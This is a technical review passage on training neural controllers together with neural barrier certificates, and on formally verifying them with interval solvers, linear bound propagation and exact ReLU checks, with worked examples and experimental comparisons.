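In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) therefore optimise the gain and the filter together. Their method covers linear systems with linear nominal controllers. In their obstacle-avoidance experiments, it could remove such unwanted stable equilibria while the safe set stayed forward invariant.

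Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of joint training in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*. They start from a given control barrier function and train a neural controller together with the class-K term α, which sets how fast the state may approach the boundary. A final layer projects the controller's output onto the inputs that satisfy the barrier inequality, so no quadratic program is needed during operation. They tested the methods on a point robot among three obstacles and measured the mean squared difference from an unsafe nominal command, where lower is better. Ordinary filters with α(r) = ωr scored 1,095 for ω = 0.1 and 379 for ω = 10. Filters that adjusted ω as they ran scored 574 and 379. The jointly trained controller averaged 226, with a standard deviation of 95 over five runs. None of these methods violated a constraint.

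This supports training the controller with its safety constraint, but it does not test learning B jointly, because B was given. The measure is also narrow, since it scores closeness to a command that may be a poor way to reach the goal. The controllers' behaviour is perhaps better evidence. A network trained only with penalties for violations drove into the gap between two obstacles, and a filter added afterwards activated too late to stop it from getting stuck. The jointly trained controller avoided the gap.

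The nominal controller matters even more when the learned barrier function is unverified, because the controller determines which inputs reach the filter. In the vision-based navigation test of *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025), every learned barrier did badly with a simple goal-seeking controller, but one had no collisions with controllers trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Filters are attractive because they are meant to work independently of the nominal controller. This result undermines that independence, although a verified barrier would restore it for safety.

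### How a violation reaches the controller's weights

In joint training, the search for B can move the controller towards one that has a certificate. Let w be the weights of the controller network π and v those of the barrier network B. At a sampled state x near the zero level, the penalty for a violated Lie-derivative condition is

L₃(x) = ReLU(Ḃ(x) + ε₃), with Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)),

where ε₃ ≥ 0 is a tolerance. If the condition holds with at least this margin, the penalty and its gradient are zero. Otherwise the gradient of L₃ equals that of Ḃ. The controller's weights affect Ḃ only through the input u = π(x), since the sample x is fixed and ∇B depends on v alone. By the chain rule,

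∂L₃/∂w = ∇B · ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂w.

From right to left, the factors give the effect of the weights on the input, the effect of the input on the state's velocity, and the effect of the velocity on Ḃ. For n state variables, m inputs and p weights, their sizes are m × p, n × m and 1 × n, so the product is a vector with one entry per weight. Gradient descent lowers Ḃ by moving w in the opposite direction to this vector.

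The earlier one-dimensional system ẋ = x + u shows the effect when B = x² − 1 is held fixed and the controller is u = −kx, with the single weight k. At x = 1 the three factors are 2, 1 and −1, so the gradient is −2. Training starts with the controller off, at k = 0. Ḃ is then 2 at the boundary, and the closed loop is unsafe, so no barrier function could certify it. With a step size of 0.1, each update on this sample raises k by 0.2. After five updates k = 1 and Ḃ = 0, which still incurs a penalty if ε₃ = 0.01. The sixth update gives k = 1.2 and Ḃ = −0.4, so B now certifies the system.

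The same penalty changes the barrier network through ∂L₃/∂v = (∂∇B/∂v) · f, so training can fix a violation by changing the controller or by reshaping B. Sometimes only reshaping B can work. For the car, the state's velocity is f = (sin θ, −u), so ∂f/∂u = (0, −1) and the gradient for the controller is −∂B/∂θ · ∂π/∂w. If B depended only on the distance error, as in B = d² − 25, this gradient would be zero and the penalty would not change the steering network. This is correct, because at d = 5 with a positive angle error the car is moving outwards whatever the steering does at that instant. B has to depend on the angle too, and training can add that dependence through the gradient for v.

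The calculation doesn't simulate trajectories, but it does require a known, differentiable f. This also holds for random dynamics, where *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) propagates gradients through the closed-loop equations to train both networks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead pass information from the certificate to the controller through the reward. They first train the controller by reinforcement learning, approximate it by a polynomial with an error bound, and try to construct a barrier certificate. If that fails, they use the failed candidate as a penalty in the reward and continue reinforcement learning. They report results for systems with up to 12 state variables. Although this method alternates between training the controller and searching for a certificate, it meets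 the same need because a failed search changes the controller.

### A first worked system

Zhao and colleagues combined these pieces in 2020 in a tool called nncontroller. Every system has the same small networks as the car, with 5 hidden neurons in the controller and 10 in the barrier function. The car's two networks together have only 62 weights and biases. They train on the 2⁸ × 2⁸ grid over the domain, with further samples from the initial and unsafe sets. The loss has three terms, one per condition of the strict barrier theorem:

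- ReLU(B(x) + ε₁), summed over the samples in the initial set,
- ReLU(−B(x) + ε₂), summed over the samples in the unsafe set,
- ReLU(Ḃ(x) + ε₃), summed over the domain samples with |B(x)| ≤ ε₄.

Constant weights balance the three sums, and only the third sum involves the controller. The tolerance ε₄ sets the width of the belt around the zero level. The other three tolerances add a margin at each sample, so that states between the samples are more likely to satisfy the conditions too. The program splits the data into 4,096 batches and updates both networks after each one. It stops when the loss is zero on every batch. If it hasn't stopped after 100 passes through the data (200 for the harder systems), it restarts with new random network weights, up to a fixed number of times.

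If the training loss reaches zero, the controller and certificate become a candidate pair. An SMT solver, iSAT3, then searches for a state that violates any of the three conditions. If it returns "unsatisfiable", this proves that no such state exists. To speed up the search, Zhao and colleagues replace the smooth activation function and its derivative with piecewise linear approximations and account for the approximation error.

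The first pair for the car, trained with ε₄ = 0.01 and the other tolerances at zero, reached zero loss but failed this check. With zero tolerances, the loss can reach zero while Ḃ is exactly zero at a sample, which the theorem doesn't allow, and there is no margin for a rise between samples or an approximation error. Zhao and colleagues kept the trained weights, raised ε₃ to 0.01 and trained further, and the new pair passed. They recommend starting with small tolerances and then raising them, because small tolerances make training faster and larger ones make verification easier.

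A larger ε₃ does not always help. Write ψ for the angle between ∇B and the velocity f, so that

Ḃ = ‖∇B‖ ‖f‖ cos ψ.

Suppose ‖∇B‖ = 1, ‖f‖ = 100 and ψ = 91°. Then Ḃ is about −1.7, a comfortable margin by the standard of ε₃ = 0.01. But the state moves almost parallel to the zero level, and an error of slightly more than one degree in the direction of the approximated gradient turns the sign positive. A fourth loss term therefore penalises the normalised Lie derivative:

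L₄(x) = ReLU( Ḃ(x) / (‖∇B(x)‖ ‖f(x, π(x))‖) + ε₅ ).

When this term is zero, cos ψ ≤ −ε₅. With ε₅ = 0.35, the value for one of the three-dimensional systems, ψ is at least 110°, so the gradient's direction can be wrong by 20° without changing the sign of Ḃ. Normalising also means that scaling B up doesn't change L₄. Without it, multiplying B by ten makes a negative Ḃ ten times more negative, which may satisfy ε₃ with no change in how the system moves.

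Zhao and colleagues trained five systems on a laptop, five times each, and verified a fine-tuned pair for every one.

| System | State variables | Average training time (s) | Fastest and slowest run (s) | Verification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a line | 2 | 26 | 15 to 65 | 8.3 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 | 44 to 478 | 15.2 |
| Duffing oscillator (a spring with cubic stiffness) | 2 | 219 | 48 to 851 | 4.7 |
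| Bicycle balancing | 3 | 766 | 123 to 1,528 | 1,344 |
| Artificial test system | 3 | 891 | 241 to 2,522 | 6,071 |

Training had to restart at least once in seven of the 25 runs. Verification was faster than training for the two-dimensional systems, but it took 22 minutes for the bicycle and 101 minutes for the artificial system. Only the Duffing oscillator passed with ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ all at zero. The bicycle's equations divide by cos² of the handlebar angle, so Zhao and colleagues substituted a new input variable by hand to remove the division before training.

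These experiments show that the method works on small problems with small networks. They do not compare it with training a controller first and certifying it afterwards on the same system. Zhao and colleagues consider their timings hard to compare with those of earlier work, which started from either a user-supplied barrier function or a controller trained in advance.

### Safe controllers that perform badly

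Critics of joint training can point to the first verified controller for the car, which was safe but left the car far from its target line. None of the three loss terms rewards approaching the line, so a controller that circles at the edge of the safe region can score as well as one that reaches the line. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this with a larger safety margin and two added stability terms. They could also tune the response by changing the radius outside which the closed-loop speed must exceed 0.05. Shrinking that radius from 0.3 to 0.05 brought the car to the line sooner but made it overshoot more.

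With suitable settings, the neural controller performed about as well as a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared inputs for a linearised model. This shows that a controller can be certified without performing badly. But matching a linear controller on a two-dimensional problem is weak evidence for neural control, and Zhao and colleagues leave better results to future work.

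Real actuators also have limits, so Zhao and colleagues pass the controller's raw output z through c · max(−1, min(1, z)), with c = 3 for the car. This guarantees that the output stays within the limit, and the proof covers the bounded controller. But where the output is saturated, its gradient with respect to the controller's weights, ∂π/∂w, is zero. During training, a violation at such a state can therefore change only the barrier network, even if the right correction would be to steer less sharply.

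A more direct way to get good performance is to start from a good controller. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), a neural controller first learns to imitate an LQR controller for 1,000 passes through the data, then trains jointly with a Lyapunov function. Zhao, Ren and colleagues instead start from a controller trained with reinforcement learning. The penalties suit this approach because they have zero gradient wherever the conditions already hold with the required margin. Training on them alone therefore changes a good controller only in response to violations, although fixing a violation at one state usually changes the controller's output at others too. The initial controller needs no guarantee of its own, because the verifier checks the final weights.

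Oh and colleagues' theorem shows that safety need not reduce performance relative to the best safe policy. Safety and performance can still conflict when the baseline is an unconstrained optimum. *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (2025) measures this conflict with a number between −1 and 1, where a negative value means that the safety input makes the performance objective worse. Weakening that input then improves performance, and in continuous time the system stays safe for any positive strength. But on a digital controller, which holds each input constant until the next time step, too weak a safety input can be unsafe.

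### The size of the certified region

A certificate is of little use if it covers only a small neighbourhood of the target. The loss that Zhao and colleagues use requires only that the zero level lie somewhere between the initial and unsafe sets, and does not reward a larger region. If the user picks a small initial set, the certified region may also be small.

Training can reward size explicitly. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, do so for a control barrier function. Let ρ(x) be the distance from a permitted state x to the edge of the permitted set. Their loss pushes B to satisfy

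min{ ρ(x) + B(x), −min over u of Ḃ(x, u) − γB(x) } = 0

at every permitted state, for a constant γ > 0. The first quantity limits how negative B may become, and the second is the barrier inequality under the best available input. Requiring the smaller one to be exactly zero leaves no unused slack, and the exact solution describes the largest safe region. On a nonlinear example, the verified network gave a larger safe region than earlier neural control barrier functions had.

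Work on a related type of certificate gives an idea of how much a certified region can grow. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a neural controller together with a storage function, which resembles a Lyapunov function but also accounts for disturbances. One condition is that a sublevel set of this function is forward invariant, as with a barrier. They start from a controller and a quadratic storage function produced by a classical method, and search a box of states for the worst violations of the conditions. After a number of passes without violations, they simulate trajectories from a larger box and enlarge the training box to include those that converge. Training ends when the box stops growing.

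The final certified regions were up to 78 times larger than the region the classical method could certify. This increase cannot be attributed to joint training alone, because the storage function also changed from quadratic to neural and the verification method was tighter than the classical one. The initial controller also already had a certificate, whereas the main argument for joint training concerns controllers without one.

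### Whether two networks are harder to train than one

With a fixed controller and a barrier function that is linear in its coefficients, the Lie derivative is linear in the unknowns and the search can be convex. Joint training loses this linearity even in one dimension. For ẋ = x + u, with u = −kx and B = ax² − 1, the Lie derivative is 2a(1 − k)x², which multiplies the unknowns a and k. Joint training can also reduce the penalty without getting closer to a valid certificate. For k = 0, the penalty at x = 1 falls as a shrinks towards zero, but Ḃ never becomes negative, and once a ≤ 1/4 the condition on the unsafe set fails at x = 2.

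However, the loss for a neural barrier is non-convex even if the controller is fixed, so joint training makes the problem harder but does not introduce the non-convexity. Learning a control barrier function alone has similar difficulties. Wang and colleagues found that early in training, the input the barrier network rates best may be the wrong one. Training can then reach a deadlock, in which any improvement at some samples causes violations at others. They trained a second network to choose the inputs, which made training easier.

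Work on Lyapunov functions suggests that the order of training and the choice of samples matter a great deal. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) first estimates the region from which trajectories converge, enlarging the training domain as it goes, and then refines the controller and the Lyapunov function with counterexamples. On a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor, the method produced nothing a verifier could confirm without the first stage, or with random samples in place of the chosen ones. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, also warns that random sampling is not enough for joint training. The small barrier networks of Zhao and colleagues reached zero loss from random weights on a plain grid, but with four state variables, a grid with 256 points per axis would have over four billion points.

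## How a verifier checks a neural barrier function

After training, the weights of both networks are fixed, so the barrier conditions depend only on the state x. The verifier must prove that no state in the domain violates these conditions, including states not sampled during training.

### The query

A verifier searches for violations, so it receives the negation of the barrier theorem's three conditions. Zhao and colleagues ask their solver whether there is a state x such that

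- x is in the initial set and B(x) > 0, or
- x is in the unsafe set and B(x) ≤ 0, or
- x is in the domain, B(x) = 0 and ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0.

If no such state exists, B is a barrier certificate. The first two lines involve only the value of B. The third is harder to check because it multiplies the gradient of B by dynamics that contain the neural controller. It also applies only where B is zero, and the verifier has to find those states.

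For a control barrier function, the third line must require that B(x) ≤ 0 and that every allowed input violates the barrier inequality. The condition on every allowed input adds a second quantifier, which makes the query harder to solve. Vertovec and colleagues remove this quantifier for systems of the form ẋ = a(x) + G(x)u in which each input has its own upper and lower limit. For these systems, Ḃ is linear in u, so the safest choice, which minimizes Ḃ, sets each input to one of its two limits depending on the sign of its coefficient in ∇B · G. This gives an explicit formula for the smallest possible Ḃ.

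### Splitting a region into intervals

Exact algebraic procedures exist for polynomial formulas, and the SMT solver Z3 can use one. These procedures don't handle sines, exponentials or tanh, so the solvers iSAT3 and dReal use intervals instead. Each solver computes a range guaranteed to contain each quantity over a box of states, discards the box if the ranges rule out a violation, and otherwise splits it.

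As an example, let the barrier network have a single neuron, B(x) = tanh(2x) − 0.5, with closed loop ẋ = −x and domain [−0.1, 0.7]. The gradient is 2(1 − tanh²(2x)), and multiplying it by −x gives the Lie derivative Ḃ. In the third line of the query, the verifier searches for a state with B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0.

| Interval | Range of B | Range of the gradient | Range of −x | Range of Ḃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
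| [−0.1, 0.7] | −0.70 to 0.39 | 0.43 to 2 | −0.7 to 0.1 | −1.4 to 0.2 | undecided, split |
| [0.3, 0.7] | 0.03 to 0.39 | | | | no zero of B |
| [−0.1, 0.3] | −0.70 to 0.04 | 1.42 to 2 | −0.3 to 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.2 | undecided, split |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | −0.70 to −0.30 | | | | no zero of B |
| [0.1, 0.3] | −0.31 to 0.04 | 1.42 to 1.93 | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.58 to −0.14 | Ḃ is negative |

The verifier settles the query by splitting the interval twice. B has no zero in the two outer pieces, and its Lie derivative Ḃ is at most −0.14 on the middle piece. More precise ranges over the whole interval would not have been enough, because the interval contains both a zero of B, at x ≈ 0.275, and negative values of x, where Ḃ is positive. Splitting puts the zero and the region of positive Ḃ in different pieces.

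Interval solvers can also work backwards from an equation. Here, B = 0 requires tanh(2x) = 0.5, which confines x to a narrow interval around 0.275, where Ḃ is about −0.41. This answers the query without any splitting when there is one neuron, but with many neurons B = 0 limits only their weighted sum, so it does little to narrow the range of each one.

Interval arithmetic also ignores how quantities are related. If z lies between 0 and 1, it computes that z − z lies between −1 and 1. In a network, hundreds of neurons depend on the same few state variables, but interval arithmetic combines their ranges as if they could all take their worst values at once. The solver compensates by splitting the domain into smaller boxes. Zhao and colleagues usually let iSAT3 split down to a width of 0.001. The car's domain contains about 53 million squares of that width, and since the check took 8.3 seconds,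 the solver must have discarded most of the domain in much larger boxes.

### Why a tolerance allows false alarms but not false proofs

The solver dReal returns either "unsatisfiable" or "δ-satisfiable", where δ is an error bound that the user sets. "δ-satisfiable" means that the query has a solution when its constraints are loosened by up to δ. For example, the third line becomes |B| ≤ δ and Ḃ ≥ −δ.

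Every true violation also satisfies the loosened constraints, but so do some harmless states. For example, the certificate x² − 1 for the system ẋ = −x remains valid when multiplied by 0.0001. With δ = 0.001, the state x = 0 then satisfies the loosened third line, since B = −0.0001 and Ḃ = 0 there. The solver may report this state as a counterexample, although it lies in the middle of the safe region. Without the scaling, |B| ≤ 0.001 implies x² ≥ 0.999, so Ḃ ≤ −1.998 and no spurious counterexample is possible.

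If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no state violates the exact conditions, because the solver discards a box only when guaranteed ranges rule out a solution in it, and no box remains. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that with dReal, "unsatisfiable" proves invariance, while "δ-satisfiable" leaves the question open. A smaller δ may settle it, but the search usually takes longer. A training loop can still use the returned state as a new sample, whether or not the violation is real.

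### Bounding the value of a network

Bound propagation uses a network's layered structure, whereas a general solver treats the network as one long formula. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. Like interval arithmetic, it does not keep track of relations between neurons. Linear bound propagation does so by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the state.

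Suppose a neuron's input y is known to lie between l and u. Over this range, the verifier encloses the activation function between two straight lines. For ReLU with l < 0 < u, the lower line can be 0, and the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The next layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs. For an upper bound on the sum, the verifier substitutes the upper line wherever the weight is positive and the lower line wherever it is negative. Repeating this through all layers gives

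A₁x + a₁ ≤ B(x) ≤ A₂x + a₂

for every x in the region. Contributions that cancel in the network can now cancel in the bounds as well.

In the one-neuron example, y = 2x runs from −0.2 to 1.4. The chord between the endpoints of the tanh curve lies below the curve, and the tangent at y = 0.5 lies above it. After subtracting 0.5, this gives

1.353x − 0.562 ≤ B(x) ≤ 1.573x − 0.431,

up to rounding. Any zero of B therefore lies between about 0.274 and 0.416. On that stretch the gradient is at least 0.43 and −x is at most −0.27, so Ḃ is below −0.11. A verifier that combined the two lines in this way would need no splitting here.

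The proof depends on every line being a true bound. For tanh on a range that includes zero, the appendix to the November 2025 version of Vertovec and colleagues' paper gives the tangent at the left end as the lower line. On the range from −0.2 to 1.4, this tangent reaches 1.34 at the right end, where tanh is 0.89, so it is not a lower bound. A program using this formula could accept an invalid certificate. The results below depend on the code using a correct formula.

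### Bounding the gradient and the Lie derivative

The barrier condition in continuous time also needs the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network with L layers is a product of matrices, one per layer:

∇B = J_L · J_{L−1} · … · J₁, with J_i = D_i W_i.

W_i contains the weights of layer i, and D_i is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of its activation functions at the current state. The weights are constant, so only the slopes vary. Over a known range of y, the verifier can enclose the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(y), between two lines, as it did for the value of tanh.

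The difficulty lies in the multiplication. Each entry of J_{i+1}J_i is a sum of products of two varying quantities, and multiplying their linear bounds would produce quadratic ones. A McCormick relaxation replaces such a product with a linear bound. Let p lie between p₁ and p₂, and q between q₁ and q₂. Both factors of (p − p₁)(q₂ − q) are non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

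pq ≤ p₁q + q₂p − p₁q₂,

which is linear in p and q. The other pairs of endpoints give one more upper bound and two lower bounds in the same way. Vertovec and colleagues start at the output layer, bound the product of the last two matrices, multiply by the next, and continue until they reach the input. The result is a pair of linear bounds on each component of ∇B. Where two valid McCormick bounds are available, they use the average, which is also valid.

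The Lie derivative multiplies this gradient by the dynamics, so the verifier must bound the dynamics too. Vertovec and colleagues replace the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion around the centre of the region, plus a guaranteed range for the remainder. For the car, sin θ on [−0.1, 0.1] becomes θ with an error of at most 0.0005. The remainder depends on the square of the distance from the centre, so it shrinks quickly as regions get smaller. If the dynamics contain a neural network, linear bound propagation supplies the bounds instead, and the same method could handle a neural controller.

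One more McCormick relaxation combines the two factors. On the piece [0.1, 0.3] of the example, p is the gradient, between 1.42 and 1.93, and q is −x, between −0.3 and −0.1. The inequality above gives

Ḃ ≤ −1.42x − 0.1p + 0.142 ≤ −1.42x,

where the second step uses p ≥ 1.42. Interval arithmetic gave the single bound −0.14 for the whole piece. The linear bound agrees at the left end but falls to about −0.43 at the right.

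### Splitting only where the bounds are too loose

Branch and bound computes such bounds for a region and splits the region if the bounds are inconclusive. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). A linear function on a simplex is largest at a corner, so with n state variables, finding its maximum takes n + 1 evaluations. They prefer simplices to boxes because the barrier inequality couples several state variables, which makes splitting along one axis at a time less effective.

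Their inequality is Ḃ ≤ −αB on the whole region B ≤ 0, with α = 1 and the best available input. For each simplex there are three outcomes:

- The upper bounds show that the conditions hold throughout, and the program moves on.
- The opposite bounds show that some state violates a condition, and the program rejects the candidate.
- Neither holds, and the program cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and tries both halves.

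The second outcome gives a true counterexample, unlike a δ-satisfiable answer. However, a violation inside the safe region only shows that the inequality fails for α = 1. A different class-K function might still work.

Smaller regions have tighter bounds, so splitting eventually ends if the inequality holds everywhere with some margin. Without a margin, it may continue indefinitely. In the Darboux benchmark, a polynomial system with two state variables, the smallest triangles cluster where B is close to zero or the barrier inequality is close to equality, and large triangles cover the rest.

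Vertovec and colleagues compared their program with dReal on identically trained tanh networks, using an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card that bounded many simplices in parallel.

| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 (exponential and sine terms) | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 | 635 |
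| Barrier 3 (Prajna's saddle-point system with an extra obstacle) | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 | 1,820 |
| Barrier 4 (aircraft avoiding an obstacle) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.37 | timed out |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.68 | timed out |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 | not applicable |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.84 | not applicable |

The program proved the conditions on the entire state space in all six cases. It was about 380 times faster than dReal on Barrier 2 and about 310 times faster on Barrier 3, although the graphics card probably accounts for part of the speedup. The larger network mainly increased the time per region, to about 16 milliseconds for Darboux compared with 0.7 for Cart-Pole. Cart-Pole was slow because it needed over three million regions, which suggests that verification time grows with the number of state variables.

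None of these benchmarks includes a neural controller. The first four have fixed equations of motion, and the last two leave the input free. The experiments therefore support the method for barrier networks but don't measure the looseness that a second network in the dynamics would add.

### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A verifier can check a ReLU barrier network without a relaxation. Each on/off pattern of neurons that can occur corresponds to a polyhedron of states, on which the network is a linear function, B(x) = w · x + b. The gradient there is the constant vector w, so the Lie derivative is w · f(x). The verifier only has to check its sign where the plane w · x + b = 0 crosses the polyhedron. If f is linear, this is a linear program, which solvers handle reliably. Otherwise it is a small nonlinear problem that no longer includes the barrier network.

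At the kinks between polyhedra, the gradient jumps, and the smooth barrier theorem does not apply. These states have zero volume, but they can still make a candidate fail. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give the example

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂, B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1,

with no limit on u. The region B ≤ 0 is a diamond, and four ReLU neurons represent B exactly. On each edge the coefficient of u in Ḃ is 1 or −1, so some input always makes Ḃ negative. At the top corner (0, 1), however, the right edge requires u ≤ −5 and the left edge requires u ≥ 5. No input does both. In fact every trajectory that starts in the diamond with x₂ > 1/5 leaves it, because |x₁| ≤ 1 there and x₂ keeps growing.

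Zhang and colleagues use a condition based on tangent cones, which describe the directions in which a state can move without leaving a set. At a kink on the zero level of the barrier function B, the velocity must point into at least one adjacent polyhedron, and B must not increase in the direction of the velocity within that polyhedron. Their program must check this condition for every combination of polyhedra that meet on the zero level. If ten polyhedra share a point, there are up to 1,023 combinations.

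Ren and colleagues found a simpler condition for a closed-loop system. For every polyhedron that the zero level properly crosses, or that has a whole face on the zero level, w · f(x) ≤ 0 must hold on the part of the zero level in that polyhedron, including the edges of that part. This condition is necessary and sufficient for forward invariance if the zero level is exactly the boundary of the region B ≤ 0 and the region has no parts without interior. It requires at most one check per polyhedron.

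An inward corner shows why the two conditions agree. Let the unsafe states be those with x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, and let the velocity near the origin be close to (1, −1). At the origin, this velocity is safe because it leads into x₂ < 0. But it carries the nearby boundary state (0, 0.001) into the unsafe quadrant. Since the velocity varies continuously, it must satisfy both edges' inequalities at the corner for the safe region to be invariant. With a control barrier function, the input may be chosen separately at each state, so the velocity need not vary continuously and this argument does not apply.

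### Finding the pieces on the zero level

A network with M neurons has up to 2^M on/off patterns, but the verifier only needs to check those that occur where the barrier function B is zero. Zhang and colleagues cover the state space with a grid of boxes and use linear bounds to discard boxes where B cannot be zero. In the remaining boxes, they use interval bound propagation to find which neurons might switch, then use a linear program to check whether each possible pattern contains a state where B = 0.

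On the Darboux system, this exact method verified a network with two layers of 512 neurons in 620 seconds by checking 1,150 patterns. For single-layer networks, dReal was slightly faster than the exact method with 20 neurons (0.36 seconds against 0.43), but had not finished after three hours with 64. Z3 did not finish within three hours even with 20 neurons. For an aircraft with three state variables, the exact method took 11,749 seconds on a network with two layers of 64 neurons, and spent all but 18 of those seconds finding the patterns.

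Later methods follow the zero level instead of searching the whole space. Ren and colleagues pick one state where B is positive and one where it is negative, then repeatedly halve the segment between them to locate a crossing. From there they move from polyhedron to polyhedron through the faces that the zero level meets, which reaches every polyhedron it passes through if the zero level is connected. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar breadth-first search and tests a simple sufficient condition on each polyhedron before resorting to the exact one. It also reduces the number of polyhedra during training by adding a loss term. This term groups the samples near the zero level into clusters and penalises differences between the activation patterns within each cluster, so that fewer neurons switch along the boundary.

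### Proving and refuting

A failed proof doesn't show whether a candidate is valid, unless the verifier can also prove the candidate wrong. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 condition for a single polyhedron applies only in the polyhedron's interior, but optimisation software cannot handle the strict inequalities that define an interior. Including the boundary can cause false alarms, because a polyhedron that touches the zero level only at a corner must then satisfy an inequality that the exact condition doesn't impose. Ren and colleagues' condition already includes the boundaries of the polyhedra it applies to, so any violation the optimiser finds refutes the candidate.

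Ren and colleagues' program first uses optimisation to search each piece for a violation. If it finds none, it asks dReal for a proof. On 24 candidate certificates for systems with two to six state variables, it proved 17 and refuted seven. The 2023 method proved five of them, all for the two-dimensional system, and was otherwise inconclusive or ran out of memory. Ren and colleagues' program was also usually much faster, by a factor of about 25 on the smallest network for the three-dimensional system. But it can still be slow on larger networks. For the six-dimensional system, widening both layers from eight neurons to 12 multiplied the running time by about 90.

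The condition is exact, but the numerical method used to check it may not be. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem on each piece can have several local optima, and an optimiser that stops at the wrong one will miss a violation. Ren and colleagues raise this objection to the 2023 method and therefore use dReal for the final proof. dReal reintroduces the tolerance δ, so the check can be inconclusive when a certificate satisfies the condition with no margin.

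### Choosing a verifier and an activation function

SMT solvers such as dReal accept almost any activation function but are practical only for small networks. Exact methods need piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. Bound propagation also accepts smooth functions, and Vertovec and colleagues chose tanh because it consistently gave the largest control invariant sets in their experiments.

Both groups used barrier networks with two layers of 64 neurons for the aircraft problem, so their speeds can be roughly compared. Bound propagation took 25 seconds with tanh, while the 2023 exact method took over three hours with ReLU on a newer computer. However, the two networks were different functions, and Vertovec and colleagues consider such a comparison not meaningful. The exact method also looked for any safe input, while bound propagation used a fixed steering law.

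That difference matters for joint training. A 32-neuron network for the same aircraft passed Zhang and colleagues' check but failed when they used dReal to check it with the nominal controller fixed. At the counterexample, B was −0.0033, just inside the boundary, and the controller made it rise at a rate of 1.30. Zhang and colleagues call this a false negative because other control inputs would have been safe. But if the controller will run without a safety filter, the verifier should report this failure.

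Bound propagation can also handle ReLU barriers by allowing any neuron that might switch to have a slope anywhere from 0 to 1. Ren and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind relied on a theorem that applies only to differentiable functions. Their own result can repair this argument, because if the bounds cover the gradients of all the polyhedra in a region, a negative upper bound on Ḃ establishes their condition on each one. An engineer can then use fast bounds on most of the zero level and the exact check only on the pieces that the bounds leave undecided.

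## The case for training on samples and learning from counterexamples

When a check fails, the verifier usually returns a state that violates one of the conditions. The obvious next step is to add that state to the training data and train again. Training on samples proves nothing, so researchers who work this way leave the proof entirely to the verifier. Training can then use any loss, network or shortcut that works.

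### The loop

The counterexample-guided loop alternates between a learner, which is the program that trains the networks, and a verifier:

1. Sample states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the domain, and choose starting weights for the controller π and the barrier function B.
2. Train both networks on the current samples until the sampled loss is zero or stops falling.
3. Ask the verifier for a state that violates any barrier condition.
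4. If the verifier proves that there is none, return π and B.
5. Otherwise add the counterexample, and usually some states near it, to the samples and go back to step 2. Give up after a set number of rounds or hours.

The loop can succeed only at step 4, so every pair it returns has a proof. A poor loss or too few samples can waste time, but they can't produce a false certificate. The same is true of the spurious counterexamples that dReal's tolerance allows, because they only become extra samples.

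Training on samples also takes little computation, because it needs no simulated trajectories. A learner can find violations without a verifier by starting from random states and following the gradient towards larger violations. The slow formal check is then needed only for candidates for which this search finds no violations.

### From Lyapunov functions to barrier certificates

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) used the loop to train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. The loss averages max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) over the samples and adds V(0)², so a true Lyapunov function has zero loss. The Lyapunov network starts from random weights, but the controller starts from an LQR solution because gradient descent has trouble finding a good controller from a random start.

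They tested the method on four problems with two to six state variables, using dReal as the verifier. Verification took at most 8% as long as training. The certified regions of attraction (sets from which every trajectory converges) were 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. For the two hardest problems, however, they slightly relaxed the conditions after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those proofs cover only the relaxed conditions. *PolarNet* (2026) still describes joint training of a controller and a Lyapunov function as the common scheme in neural Lyapunov control, though not every method uses counterexamples.

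Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, applied the loop to barrier functions for closed-loop systems, without training a controller. They found that if the loss only penalises samples in a belt around the zero level where Ḃ is not negative, training often lowers the loss by producing a function B with no samples in the belt, whatever its width. They therefore reward belt samples where Ḃ is negative, up to a cap, so that an empty belt no longer gives the lowest loss.

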